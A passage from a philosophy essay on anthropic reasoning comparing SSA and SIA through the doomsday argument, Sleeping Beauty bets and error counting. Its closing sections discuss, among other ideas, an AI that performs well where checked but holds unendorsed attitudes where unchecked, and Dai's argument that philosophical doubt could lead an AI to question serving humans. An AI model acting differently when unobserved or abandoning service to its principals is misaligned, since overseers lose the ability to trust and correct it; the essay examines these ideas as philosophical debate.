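Adelstein claims, more strongly than Thomas, that anyone who rejects SIA has to accept the doomsday argument. Your early birth rank is evidence for a short history over a long one, and if a world with more people is no more likely to contain you, your existence does not offset that evidence.

As in the case of Quantum Joe, the conclusion also applies to chance events that haven't happened yet. Suppose a machine will soon pick a whole number from 1 to 50 and will destroy humanity if it picks 47, and that humanity faces no other serious danger. If survival would multiply the number of people who ever live by 1,000, the odds on 47 rise from 1:49 to 1,000:49, a credence of about 95%. The example is meant to answer Ćirković, who suggested that people in such stories should doubt the set-up instead of expecting something extraordinary to happen. Here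 the machine is by far the most likely way for humanity to end early, so doubting the set-up does little to avoid the conclusion.

Adelstein also answers people who leave future humans out of the reference class. In his example, Adam is the only person so far, but he doesn't know who he is or when he lives. He thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants and that the total number of humans will reach ten billion. Being told that he is not the first would show him that the first human had descendants. So, by Bayes' rule, being told that he is the first must raise his credence that the first human has no descendants. If God then says that Adam will have billions of descendants unless 20 tosses of a fair coin all land heads, Adam should be more than 99.9% confident that they will all land heads.

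The argument applies to anyone who updates by Bayes' rule and divides their credence evenly within each world. It also shows why a compromise with SIA doesn't help. A rule that favoured populous worlds in proportion to the square root of their populations would cancel only a factor of 1,000 from a doomsday shift of a million, leaving a factor of 1,000.

The argument doesn't work against every alternative, however. David Builes holds that finding yourself early should leave the odds between histories alone, and Adelstein replies that this breaks the rules of probability. Discovering that you are late rules out the short history, so if discovering that you are early never favoured the short history, your credence in a long one could only go up. Builes has to accept that consequence, as every double halfer already does. A supporter of UDASSA can respond differently. UDASSA gives more weight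 to positions with short descriptions, and an early birth rank may have a shorter description than a late one. Being early would then be less surprising in a long history, and the shift towards a short history would be smaller. Adelstein has shown that avoiding the doomsday argument without SIA requires giving up Bayes' rule or the even split. Most people will be reluctant to give up either, but doing so isn't contradictory.

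Adelstein then compares SIA's strange results with those of its rivals. SIA can make you confident that an unlikely event occurred in the past, if you would probably not have existed otherwise. This resembles ordinary inference, since we often accept unlikely past events because they explain what we now observe. SSA can make you confident that an unlikely event will happen, even though a future event can't explain anything you have observed so far. This difference favours SIA. SSA also has odd results about the past. If archaeologists found evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric people just like us, someone who accepts SSA would have to doubt the evidence, because being born after so many of them would be surprising.

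### What a ticket is worth

Bets seem to be a neutral test of the two assumptions, because someone who follows a bad rule should lose money. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and one person is created if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. Each person may buy a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. They are all in the same situation and think the same way, so either everyone buys or nobody does. What is the highest price, x, that each person should pay?

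A buyer loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails. Someone who keeps the coin's odds of 1:1 and cares about the total winnings of everyone who exists counts the gain on tails twice:

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = (2 − 3x)/2.

This is positive as long as x is below 2/3. Someone with the same odds who cares about the average winnings per person counts the gain once:

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = (1 − 2x)/2.

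The highest acceptable price is then 1/2. Now take someone who accepts SIA and so has a credence of 2/3 in tails. If this person also cares about the total and counts both purchases, the calculation is

1/3 × (−x) + 2/3 × 2(1 − x) = (4 − 5x)/3,

and the highest price is 4/5.

| Credence in tails | Counting one ticket, or the average | Counting every ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (the coin's odds, or SSA) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
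| 2/3 (SIA) | 2/3 | 4/5 |

Someone who pays up to 2/3 for a ticket might accept SIA and consider only their own ticket, or accept SSA and consider everyone's, so their assumption can't be inferred from the price alone.

One might eliminate some of these combinations by finding bets that they recommend but that together guarantee a loss. Sleeping Beauty is a convenient test case because she exists before the toss and can bet on Sunday as well as when she wakes. Suppose she accepts SIA and, when deciding whether to buy a ticket, counts the purchases at every waking. She will pay 0.75 for each ticket, for a total loss of 0.75 on heads and a total gain of 0.50 on tails. On Sunday, when her credence in heads is 1/2, she will also accept a bet that wins 0.65 on heads and loses 0.60 on tails. Together the bets lose 0.10 whichever way the coin lands.

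Combining SSA with counting only the present ticket does no better. Beauty will then pay 0.45 at each waking for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, so she gains 0.55 on heads and loses 0.90 on tails. On Sunday she will also accept a bet that loses 0.70 on heads and wins 0.75 on tails, which makes her total loss 0.15 either way. Under each of the other two combinations, the most Beauty will pay for the ticket on tails is 2/3, which is the price she would choose on Sunday if she could fix it in advance.

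Whether you should count the other tickets depends on your decision theory. Causal decision theory considers only what your own choice brings about, while evidential decision theory also considers what your choice indicates, including what your copies will do. These bets therefore suggest pairing SIA with causal decision theory, and SSA with evidential decision theory. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that people who find both evidential decision theory and SIA convincing need not give one up. A defender of that combination can say that the guaranteed loss is a loss only by Sunday's standards, and that Beauty has different evidence when she wakes. This reply is less persuasive when all the money belongs to one person who will have to live with the result. A bet tests a rule for credences only in combination with a decision theory and a view about whose winnings matter.

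Stuart Armstrong concluded that only decisions matter, and his anthropic decision theory doesn't assign probabilities to being one person or another. You keep the ordinary probability of each world and choose as if you controlled every decision linked to yours. The creatures in the coin example would then pay up to 2/3 for a ticket if they care about total welfare, and up to 1/2 if they care about average welfare. People who accept SIA and SSA, respectively, would pay the same prices if each considered only their own ticket, but here the difference comes entirely from the creatures' values. Similarly, someone who cares about total welfare might act like the presumptuous philosopher, because a decision that suits the larger universe benefits a trillion times as many people.

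The theory gives consistent advice without a reference class, and it explains why people with different values find different prices natural. It is harder to apply to someone who cares only about their own welfare and doesn't know which person they are, because that preference doesn't determine how to add up the results for different people. The theory also can't determine how confident someone should be when nothing they do depends on the answer, as with an astronomer who is simply curious whether the universe is large.

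### Counting errors

Accuracy might decide between the assumptions, even though bets can't. If the coin is tossed 1,000 times, it lands heads about 500 times and tails about 500 times. The heads create about 500 people and the tails about 1,000, so if everybody guesses tails, about two thirds of them are right. This seems to support SIA's credence of 2/3 in tails.

The same argument is available for a credence, q, in tails. A standard measure of its error is the squared distance from the truth, which is q² on heads and (1 − q)² on tails. If every person's error counts equally, tails counts twice, and the total is proportional to

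q² + 2(1 − q)².

This is smallest when q is 2/3. If every toss counts equally, however many people it creates, the total is proportional to

q² + (1 − q)²,

which is smallest when q is 1/2.

| Credence in tails | Average error per person | Average error per toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

SIA therefore does better when errors are counted per person, and SSA does better when they are counted per toss. Beliefs belong to people, which is a reason to count per person, but SSA's supporters can reject that count in the case where the rules disagree. If all 1,000 tosses happen in one world, the reference class contains 1,500 people, 1,000 of whom exist because of tails, so both rules give tails a probability of 2/3. The rules disagree about a single toss, when the people who would have existed if the coin had landed the other way never exist. Counting errors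 per person then means including the errors of merely possible people, who SSA's supporters say should not count.

### Whether there is a right answer

The philosopher of physics Emily Adlam concludes in *Against Self-Location* (2024) that some of these questions have no right answer. Adlam distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about where or when you are. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, each possible answer belongs to a different possible world, because in any one world you woke at one time. Adlam calls this superficially self-locating uncertainty, and evidence about how long people sleep is relevant to it. If someone has made an exact copy of you and you don't know which of the two you are, both answers belong to the same world. Adlam calls this purely self-locating uncertainty and argues that any credences about it are rational as long as they obey the laws of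 probability.

Suppose someone destroys your body, makes five copies of it, and randomly assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. Each copy is kept unconscious for a year and fed in proportion to its number, and on waking it has to bet on what its number is. If the copies want as many of them as possible to win, they should all bet on 1, but if they care about each copy in proportion to its weight, they may do better to bet on 10. Once they have decided how much each copy matters, their bets are fixed, and no experiment could show that they had the wrong credences. Adlam concludes that for practical purposes, credences about which copy you are only record how much you care about each copy. Adlam's *Questioning Self-Location* gives another example, with seven duplicates who have different hair colours. If the one with red hair is about to die, the others might reasonably ignore its winnings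 when they choose a bet.

The rest of the argument is about whether to split probability evenly among the copies. If you divide the results of rolling a die into "one" and "not one" and treat them as equally likely, you get a probability of 1/2 for a one. We divide the results into six instead because of how people throw dice, and we can check the answer by rolling the die. But no process drops you into one copy or another, so we have no similar basis for giving each copy an equal share rather than, say, a share in proportion to its weight.

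If Adlam is right, SSA and SIA both lose the principle of indifference they share. Adlam sets aside mixed cases like Sleeping Beauty, but suggests that the double-halfer view is correct there. You would divide your credence among possible worlds on ordinary grounds, then split each world's share however you liked among the people you might be in that world.

Builes objects that splitting your credence unevenly between being the original and being the copy commits you to a strange disagreement. If you are more confident of being the original, you know that your copy, who has the same evidence, is just as confident of being the original. Adlam replies that disagreement is a sign of error only if one answer is uniquely rational. This reply is consistent, but it makes these credences look more like tastes than beliefs.

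Adlam credits another objection to Kelvin McQueen. If none of the people you might be is a simulation, you can be certain that you are not one, so if one in a thousand is, it seems that you should still be nearly certain. Adlam replies that certainty in the first case is really about whether experiences like yours are compatible with being a simulation, and that the answer changes completely when even one simulated person has them. But whether you are the simulated person in the second case is a separate question, and Adlam has to allow you to answer yes with 99% confidence, for no reason.

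The argument about bets also proves less than it seems to. Someone who cares only about their own winnings has a definite goal, but that goal doesn't determine how much weight to give each copy, because they don't know which copy they are, so they also need credences to choose a bet. Adlam can still say that nothing determines those credences.

Thomas's principle creates a different difficulty for Adlam's view. After Beauty learns that either the coin landed heads and it is Monday, or it landed tails and it is Tuesday, her uncertainty is only superficially self-locating, and Adlam can agree that the chance of 1/2 applies. By Bayes' rule, this limits how she could have divided her credence between Monday and Tuesday beforehand. In reply to Elga's similar argument about Al and his duplicate, Adlam denies that your credence in one claim, supposing a second is true, must equal your credence in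 the first after you learn the second. This blocks both derivations, but it gives up the usual connection between supposing and learning in the cases where these arguments rely on it.

The most serious problem is for science in a very large universe. If purely self-locating information can never change your credences about the world, your reading of 2.7 kelvin is no evidence about the temperature of the microwave background, and the problem of freak observers returns. Adlam accepts a similar consequence for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every result of a measurement occurs. This consequence may count against that interpretation, but in a large enough universe it would apply to every measurement.

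Dogramaci and colleagues explore a position between Adlam's freedom and the even split. They worry that if most people with your evidence are Boltzmann brains, an even split means you must either reject the science that predicts such brains or believe that you are massively deceived. You could avoid this by giving less credence to being a deceived person than to being an undeceived one in the same world, for example a tenth as much. In their test case, one undeceived person lives on Monday, and a fair coin toss then determines whether the only person on Tuesday is deceived (heads) or not (tails). If you suppose it is Monday, SSA with this bias gives heads a credence of 20/31, or about 65%, even though the coin hasn't been tossed yet. SIA with the same bias gives 1/2.

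An uneven split can therefore be consistent with the chance of a future toss, which removes one reason for thinking the split must be even. But this approach requires a definition of deception, which is hard to give. Suppose you press a button that you know will shine red light on a white wall, making it look red. If a misleading appearance is enough to count as deception, a strong bias against being deceived could make you confident that the wall really is red.

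## Whether idealized deliberators would agree

No argument for choosing between SSA and SIA forces an opponent into contradiction. Supporters of SSA can insist that an extra waking matters, and supporters of SIA can accept the presumptuous philosopher's odds. Perhaps people have not thought about the problem for long enough. If so, it might be wise to leave it to an idealized deliberator, an imagined reasoner with far more time, information and skill than a real one, or to an AI that reasons as we would want it to.

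### Hugh and his copies

In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed an unusually exact description of such a deliberator. Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as the best way he knew to specify a human's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

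Nobody can build HCH itself, but Christiano also defined versions that are possible to build. In one, an algorithm predicts what a human would say after consulting the algorithm's own predictions. Such a version can't be more capable than its algorithm, and it can do less if the human is more cautious about what to ask and believe.

Suppose Hugh asks whether to accept SSA or SIA. He could have one copy check what each rule implies about Sleeping Beauty and another look for a third rule, and those copies could divide their tasks further. But some questions don't divide well, such as how bad it is that, under SIA, a philosopher can rightly tell physicists not to bother with their experiment. Copies can collect analogies and past mistakes, but eventually one of them has to judge how bad the result seems. Every copy has Hugh's intuitions, so adding more wouldn't change the reaction. Bostrom's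 copies might conclude that SIA is close to refuted, while Olum's might conclude that the philosopher is right.

To advise a person in a dark room, the deliberator must also know every relevant argument but no more about the coin than that person does. Someone who knew everything about the world would know how the coin landed and would need neither rule. To be usable, the advice must also cover infinite worlds and, if it relies on a reference class, identify the members of that class.

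### What more thinking can settle

Much of the dispute is mathematical, and competent deliberators would agree about that part. For example, they would all see that in the jacket case nobody can accept Bayes' rule and an even split and still have moderate confidence both in the dark and in the light. They might still disagree about what to give up, because the proof doesn't show which choice is least bad. Supporters of SIA give up moderate confidence in the dark, and supporters of SSA with everyone in the reference class give it up in the light. Double-halfers reject Bayes' rule, and supporters of UDASSA reject the even split.

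More thought might also produce a better theory. Carlsmith calls it "Anthropic Theory X", a name Nick Beckstead suggested after the "Theory X" that Derek Parfit sought in population ethics. Philosophers have proved that no theory in population ethics can meet certain lists of plausible requirements. Carlsmith knew of no comparable proof about anthropics, so the search could still succeed. But he is pessimistic, because the results people want, such as 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty, depend on the same reasoning as the ones they reject.

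Considering infinite worlds may make agreement more likely, because neither SSA nor SIA can handle them without further definitions. Carlsmith suspects that infinite worlds would require a new theory rather than a repaired version of SSA or SIA. Such a theory might show that some of the present disagreement depends on assumptions that make sense only in finite worlds.

### When a proof increases disagreement

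It is natural to expect that people who know the same proofs will move closer together, but this depends on what the proofs show. Take two claims:

A: Beauty's credence should not depend on whether the experiment includes a waking that she knows she isn't having.

C: Nobody should be nearly certain of a theory of physics just because it implies more observers.

Ann starts with a credence of 90% in A and 70% in C. Ben starts with 70% in A and 90% in C. Assume that each treats the two claims as independent. They then learn a proof that A and C can't both be true.

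Ann gave "A but not C" a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, "C but not A" 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and "neither" 0.03. After ruling out "both", she divides each figure by their sum, 0.37. Her credence in A is now 73%. Ben's figures for the first two possibilities are reversed, so his credence in A falls to 19%. They were 20 percentage points apart on A and are now 54 points apart, although neither has made a mistake.

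Now suppose someone derives A from a further premise. Ann and Ben are both 99% sure of this premise and had treated it as independent of the other two claims.

| | Ann: A | Ann: C | Ben: A | Ben: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| After learning that A and C conflict | 73% | 19% | 19% | 73% |
| After the derivation of A | 99.6% | 0.3% | 96% | 4% |

The best case for convergence is that deliberators who start far apart will agree if somebody finds an argument from a premise they all accept with great confidence. Supporters and opponents of SIA, for example, already agree that it cancels the basic doomsday argument, because anyone can check the arithmetic.

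Better reasoners would also make fewer errors. They would not think that SIA favours worlds for containing observers you know you are not, and they might be less prone to biases about large numbers. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organization Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog says people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it. Perhaps someone who could picture a trillion wakings would find near-certainty in tails as natural as a credence of 2/3 when there are two wakings. But that person might instead decide that 2/3 was a mistake, and had looked harmless only because the numbers were small.

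Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people know many things they can't verify, for example that stars still exist after they move beyond the part of the universe we can see. Evolution didn't select for philosophical knowledge, so a general ability to reason must have produced it, and a more capable AI might have more of that ability. The post's examples include the claim that the right answer to Sleeping Beauty is 1/3, but this is a poor example because philosophers who know the same arguments, including David Lewis, have answered 1/2.

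Dorr and Arntzenius know the argument from the extra waking as well as anyone and still prefer a version of SSA in cosmology, which is further evidence against convergence. They disagree with SIA's supporters about how much an absurd result should count against a theory. Bentham's Bulldog also recognizes that careful reflection might only make a person's beliefs consistent, so that someone with the wrong starting points would remain wrong.

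Even if deliberators agreed on an answer after a thousand years, someone might later overturn it. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai, the originator of UDASSA, compares philosophy to a process in which new arguments and counterarguments never stop arriving, so that "you never really know when you've arrived at a correct answer".

### Which deliberators count

Carlsmith has examined a similar proposal about values, that what is good for you is whatever an idealized version of you would want. He worries mainly that there are many ways to idealize a person and no neutral way to choose among them. If the proposal is to have ten copies of you think for a thousand years and check each other's reasoning, one could ask why not a hundred copies, or a million years, or a second group to check the first. The order in which the copies meet the arguments might also matter. A deliberator who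 first hears the argument from the extra waking may come to see the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion as an acceptable drawback, while one who hears about the philosopher first may look for a flaw in the argument from the extra waking.

Letting the person choose the idealization procedure doesn't help much. Your present self may choose badly, or be unable to decide how much weight to give simplicity relative to intuition. If your idealized self chooses, you must already have decided how to idealize yourself. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one the best voting procedure would select.

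How far this worry extends to credences depends on whether the deliberators' agreement indicates the correct credence or makes it correct. If the evidence supports one credence regardless of what anyone thinks, their agreement is a sign of what that credence is, just as agreement among good witnesses is a sign of what happened. The details of the procedure then matter only because they affect its reliability. But if Adlam is right that some self-locating questions have no correct answer, agreement can't be a sign of one. The procedure would have to make an answer correct, and someone who preferred another procedure would have no reason to accept the result.

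In either case, if nearly every reasonable procedure led to SIA, it would hardly matter which one we used. One could argue that it is therefore safe to defer to the deliberators, because you gain by following them if they converge, and you lose nothing if they don't, since no answer was better than the others. That is good advice for someone who has no firm opinion, but a person who finds one premise compelling risks giving it up for a conclusion that depended on the order in which imagined copies read the arguments. Carlsmith sees idealized selves as advisers, and thinks you still have to decide how much authority to give them.

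### Leaving the question to AI

Some people who work on AI safety classify anthropics as a "wisdom concept", meaning that it helps to define what would count as a catastrophic mistake and that there is no clear way to verify objectively which views about it are more correct. Anthropics helps to define catastrophic mistakes because whether a decision was reckless depends on the credences the decision-maker should have had. The choice between SSA and SIA can determine whether an AI forecaster gives our civilization an 89% or a 0.01% chance of spreading through space, and the forecaster will judge some gambles differently depending on which estimate it holds.

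The argument is that we can't safely leave all thinking about wisdom concepts to future AI systems. The first systems we trust with the question will start with some attitude to it, and they will shape later systems. An AI may obey its instructions and give excellent answers wherever anyone can check them, but this doesn't show that it has attitudes we would endorse where no one can check. It might defend its principles by pointing out that they have worked well, but those principles are also its standard for what counts as working. In the dispute over accuracy, for example, SIA has the better record if you count errors per person, and SSA does if you count them per toss.

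Deferring to a wiser version of oneself can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose an AI commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of its present self would want, and defines "maximally wise" using its present method for setting priors. If it later concludes that this method was a mistake, the commitment will still bind it.

Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by Carl Shulman for testing AI systems before trusting them. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might rely more on intuitions and another on simplicity. The developers would find out which system does best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask it the questions nobody can check.

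The plan might show how much weight simplicity deserves in science, but it is harder to use for comparing SSA and SIA. The two rules agree about a long run of coin tosses in one world, so neither would score better. They disagree about a single toss, but the developers would learn very little from one. A system that did well in physics because it favoured simple theories might then choose SIA for its simplicity. Its success in physics would be a good reason to trust that choice only if simplicity is as useful a guide to rules of reasoning as it is to laws of nature, which is disputed.

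The post also proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, that the best systems grade the next generation, and so on. The graders are supposed to reward competence instead of agreement, but Bentham's Bulldog allows that a sufficiently wrong answer is itself evidence of bad reasoning. A grader who thinks the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion is absurd could therefore mark down an AI for accepting SIA, and each later generation might inherit the preference. A Forethought podcast raises a similar worry about moral reasoning, that selecting against answers which seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. SSA and SIA both have weird consequences, so such a process would probably favour whichever rule's consequences were more familiar to the graders.

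Wei Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) lists five ways in which humanity might get hard philosophical questions right. We could solve them before building advanced AI. We could come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into an AI. An AI could learn to do philosophy from humans or from simulations of them. We could stop technological progress for thousands or millions of years while we worked on the questions. Or AI systems could follow and protect their users until enough of those users had worked out the answers. Dai expects competition, poor coordination and human weaknesses to make something go wrong with each of them. In the last case, for example, an AI may have to ask its user many questions, which may corrupt the user's judgment.

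Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, is more optimistic. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to be able to do philosophy as humans would on reflection, and worries more about whether it will be disposed to do so. If some questions have no objectively right method, someone will have to teach an AI our method, because it won't find it just by being clever. He also notes that philosophers can see where a consensus forms but can't check whether it is right.

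In a reply to that essay, Dai says this understates the difficulty. AI systems could overtake humans in most fields while their philosophy lagged behind, and by then it might be too late to pause. Dai also points out that much human philosophy must be wrong, since philosophers disagree so much. An AI that learned from all of us would learn our disagreements, while one that learned from a single tradition would impose it on everyone else. Training an AI on the Sleeping Beauty literature raises this problem on a small scale, because philosophers defend both 1/2 and 1/3.

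In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai adds that efforts to make an AI serve humans may make it worse at philosophy. A competent philosopher should be unsure about the nature of values, and that uncertainty gives an AI some reason to doubt that it should serve us. Training could suppress this doubt and distort the reasoning behind it. Dai's argument is about ethics, but something similar could happen with anthropics. Developers who didn't want an AI to conclude that it was almost certainly in a simulation might train it to reject any reasoning that led to that conclusion, including SIA.

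These are good reasons not to let an AI's first answer become permanent, but they don't require anyone to solve anthropics before using AI. Carlsmith argues that we need to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path. In *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), he recommends keeping options open for a wiser civilization, a view he calls "wisdom longtermism". Meanwhile, an AI forecaster could report the credences each rule supports so that people can see how much the choice of rule matters.

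### Spreading credence over the rules

Sometimes a decision can't wait, and whoever makes it needs a single probability. The obvious method is to take a weighted average of the two rules' answers. Weighting the rules equally gives these results for the presumptuous philosopher and the doomsday argument.

| | SSA | SIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in the larger universe | 50% | almost 100% | 75% |
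| Credence in 200 billion humans instead of 200 trillion, with a prior of 10% | 99% | 10% | 55% |

The averages respond oddly to new evidence. Suppose the physicists get an experimental result that is 1,000 times more probable if the universe is small. If you update under each rule separately and then average, SSA gives the larger universe about 0.1% and SIA still gives it almost 100%, so your credence is about 50%. It would still be about 50% if the result were a million times more probable in the small universe. If you instead treat the average as your own credence and update that on the first result, your odds go from 3:1 in favour of the larger universe to about 333:1 against it, a credence of 0.3%.

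The second method is ordinary Bayesian updating, but it also changes the weights. SIA made the experimental result very improbable, so its weight falls from 50% to about 0.2%. One result in physics would almost refute a rule of reasoning, which is strange if SIA is a claim about what evidence supports rather than a prediction. The first method keeps the weights fixed whatever the experiment shows, but it still gives 50% weight to the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning.

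If experiments can change the weights, your existence might change them too. In Carlsmith's SIA story, God draws people from a hat, and in his SSA story, God was always going to create you. Taken literally, these stories give your existence different probabilities. Suppose the hat holds 10^36 people, just enough to fill the larger universe. In the SIA story, you were certain to exist if the universe is large and almost certain not to if it is small, so your existence had a probability of about 1/2. In the SSA story, it had a probability of 1. Learning that you exist therefore lowers the weight on SIA from 1/2 to 1/3, and your credence in the larger universe is 67% instead of 75%. If the hat holds 1,000 times as many people, the weight on SIA falls to about one in 2,000 and your credence in the larger universe to almost exactly 50%. The size of the hat thus has a large effect on the mixture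 even though it doesn't change the answer under either rule.

In the doomsday case, your birth rank is also evidence. With a hat of 200 trillion people, you are about 101 times more likely to exist with your particular birth rank in the SSA story than in the SIA story. If you start with equal weights on the two stories, your credence in the smaller total should then be about 98%, not 55%.

A supporter of SIA can reasonably reject this calculation. Carlsmith defines the rule by its arithmetic, without the hat, and on that definition "the probability that you exist if SIA is true" has no clear meaning. The weights must then come from philosophical judgment about each rule's drawbacks, which is what Ann and Ben disagreed about. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they depend on how you list the options. SSA with a class of all humans and SSA with a class of only people in our own century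 are different rules, and only the first produces the doomsday shift. If you give half the weight to SIA and a quarter to each version of SSA, your credence in the smaller total is 32%. If you weight all three equally, it is 40%.

A higher-level rule for setting the weights would need its own justification, and it might assume an answer to the original dispute. For example, anyone who uses Bayes' rule to decide how much weight to give the double-halfer view has already rejected part of it.
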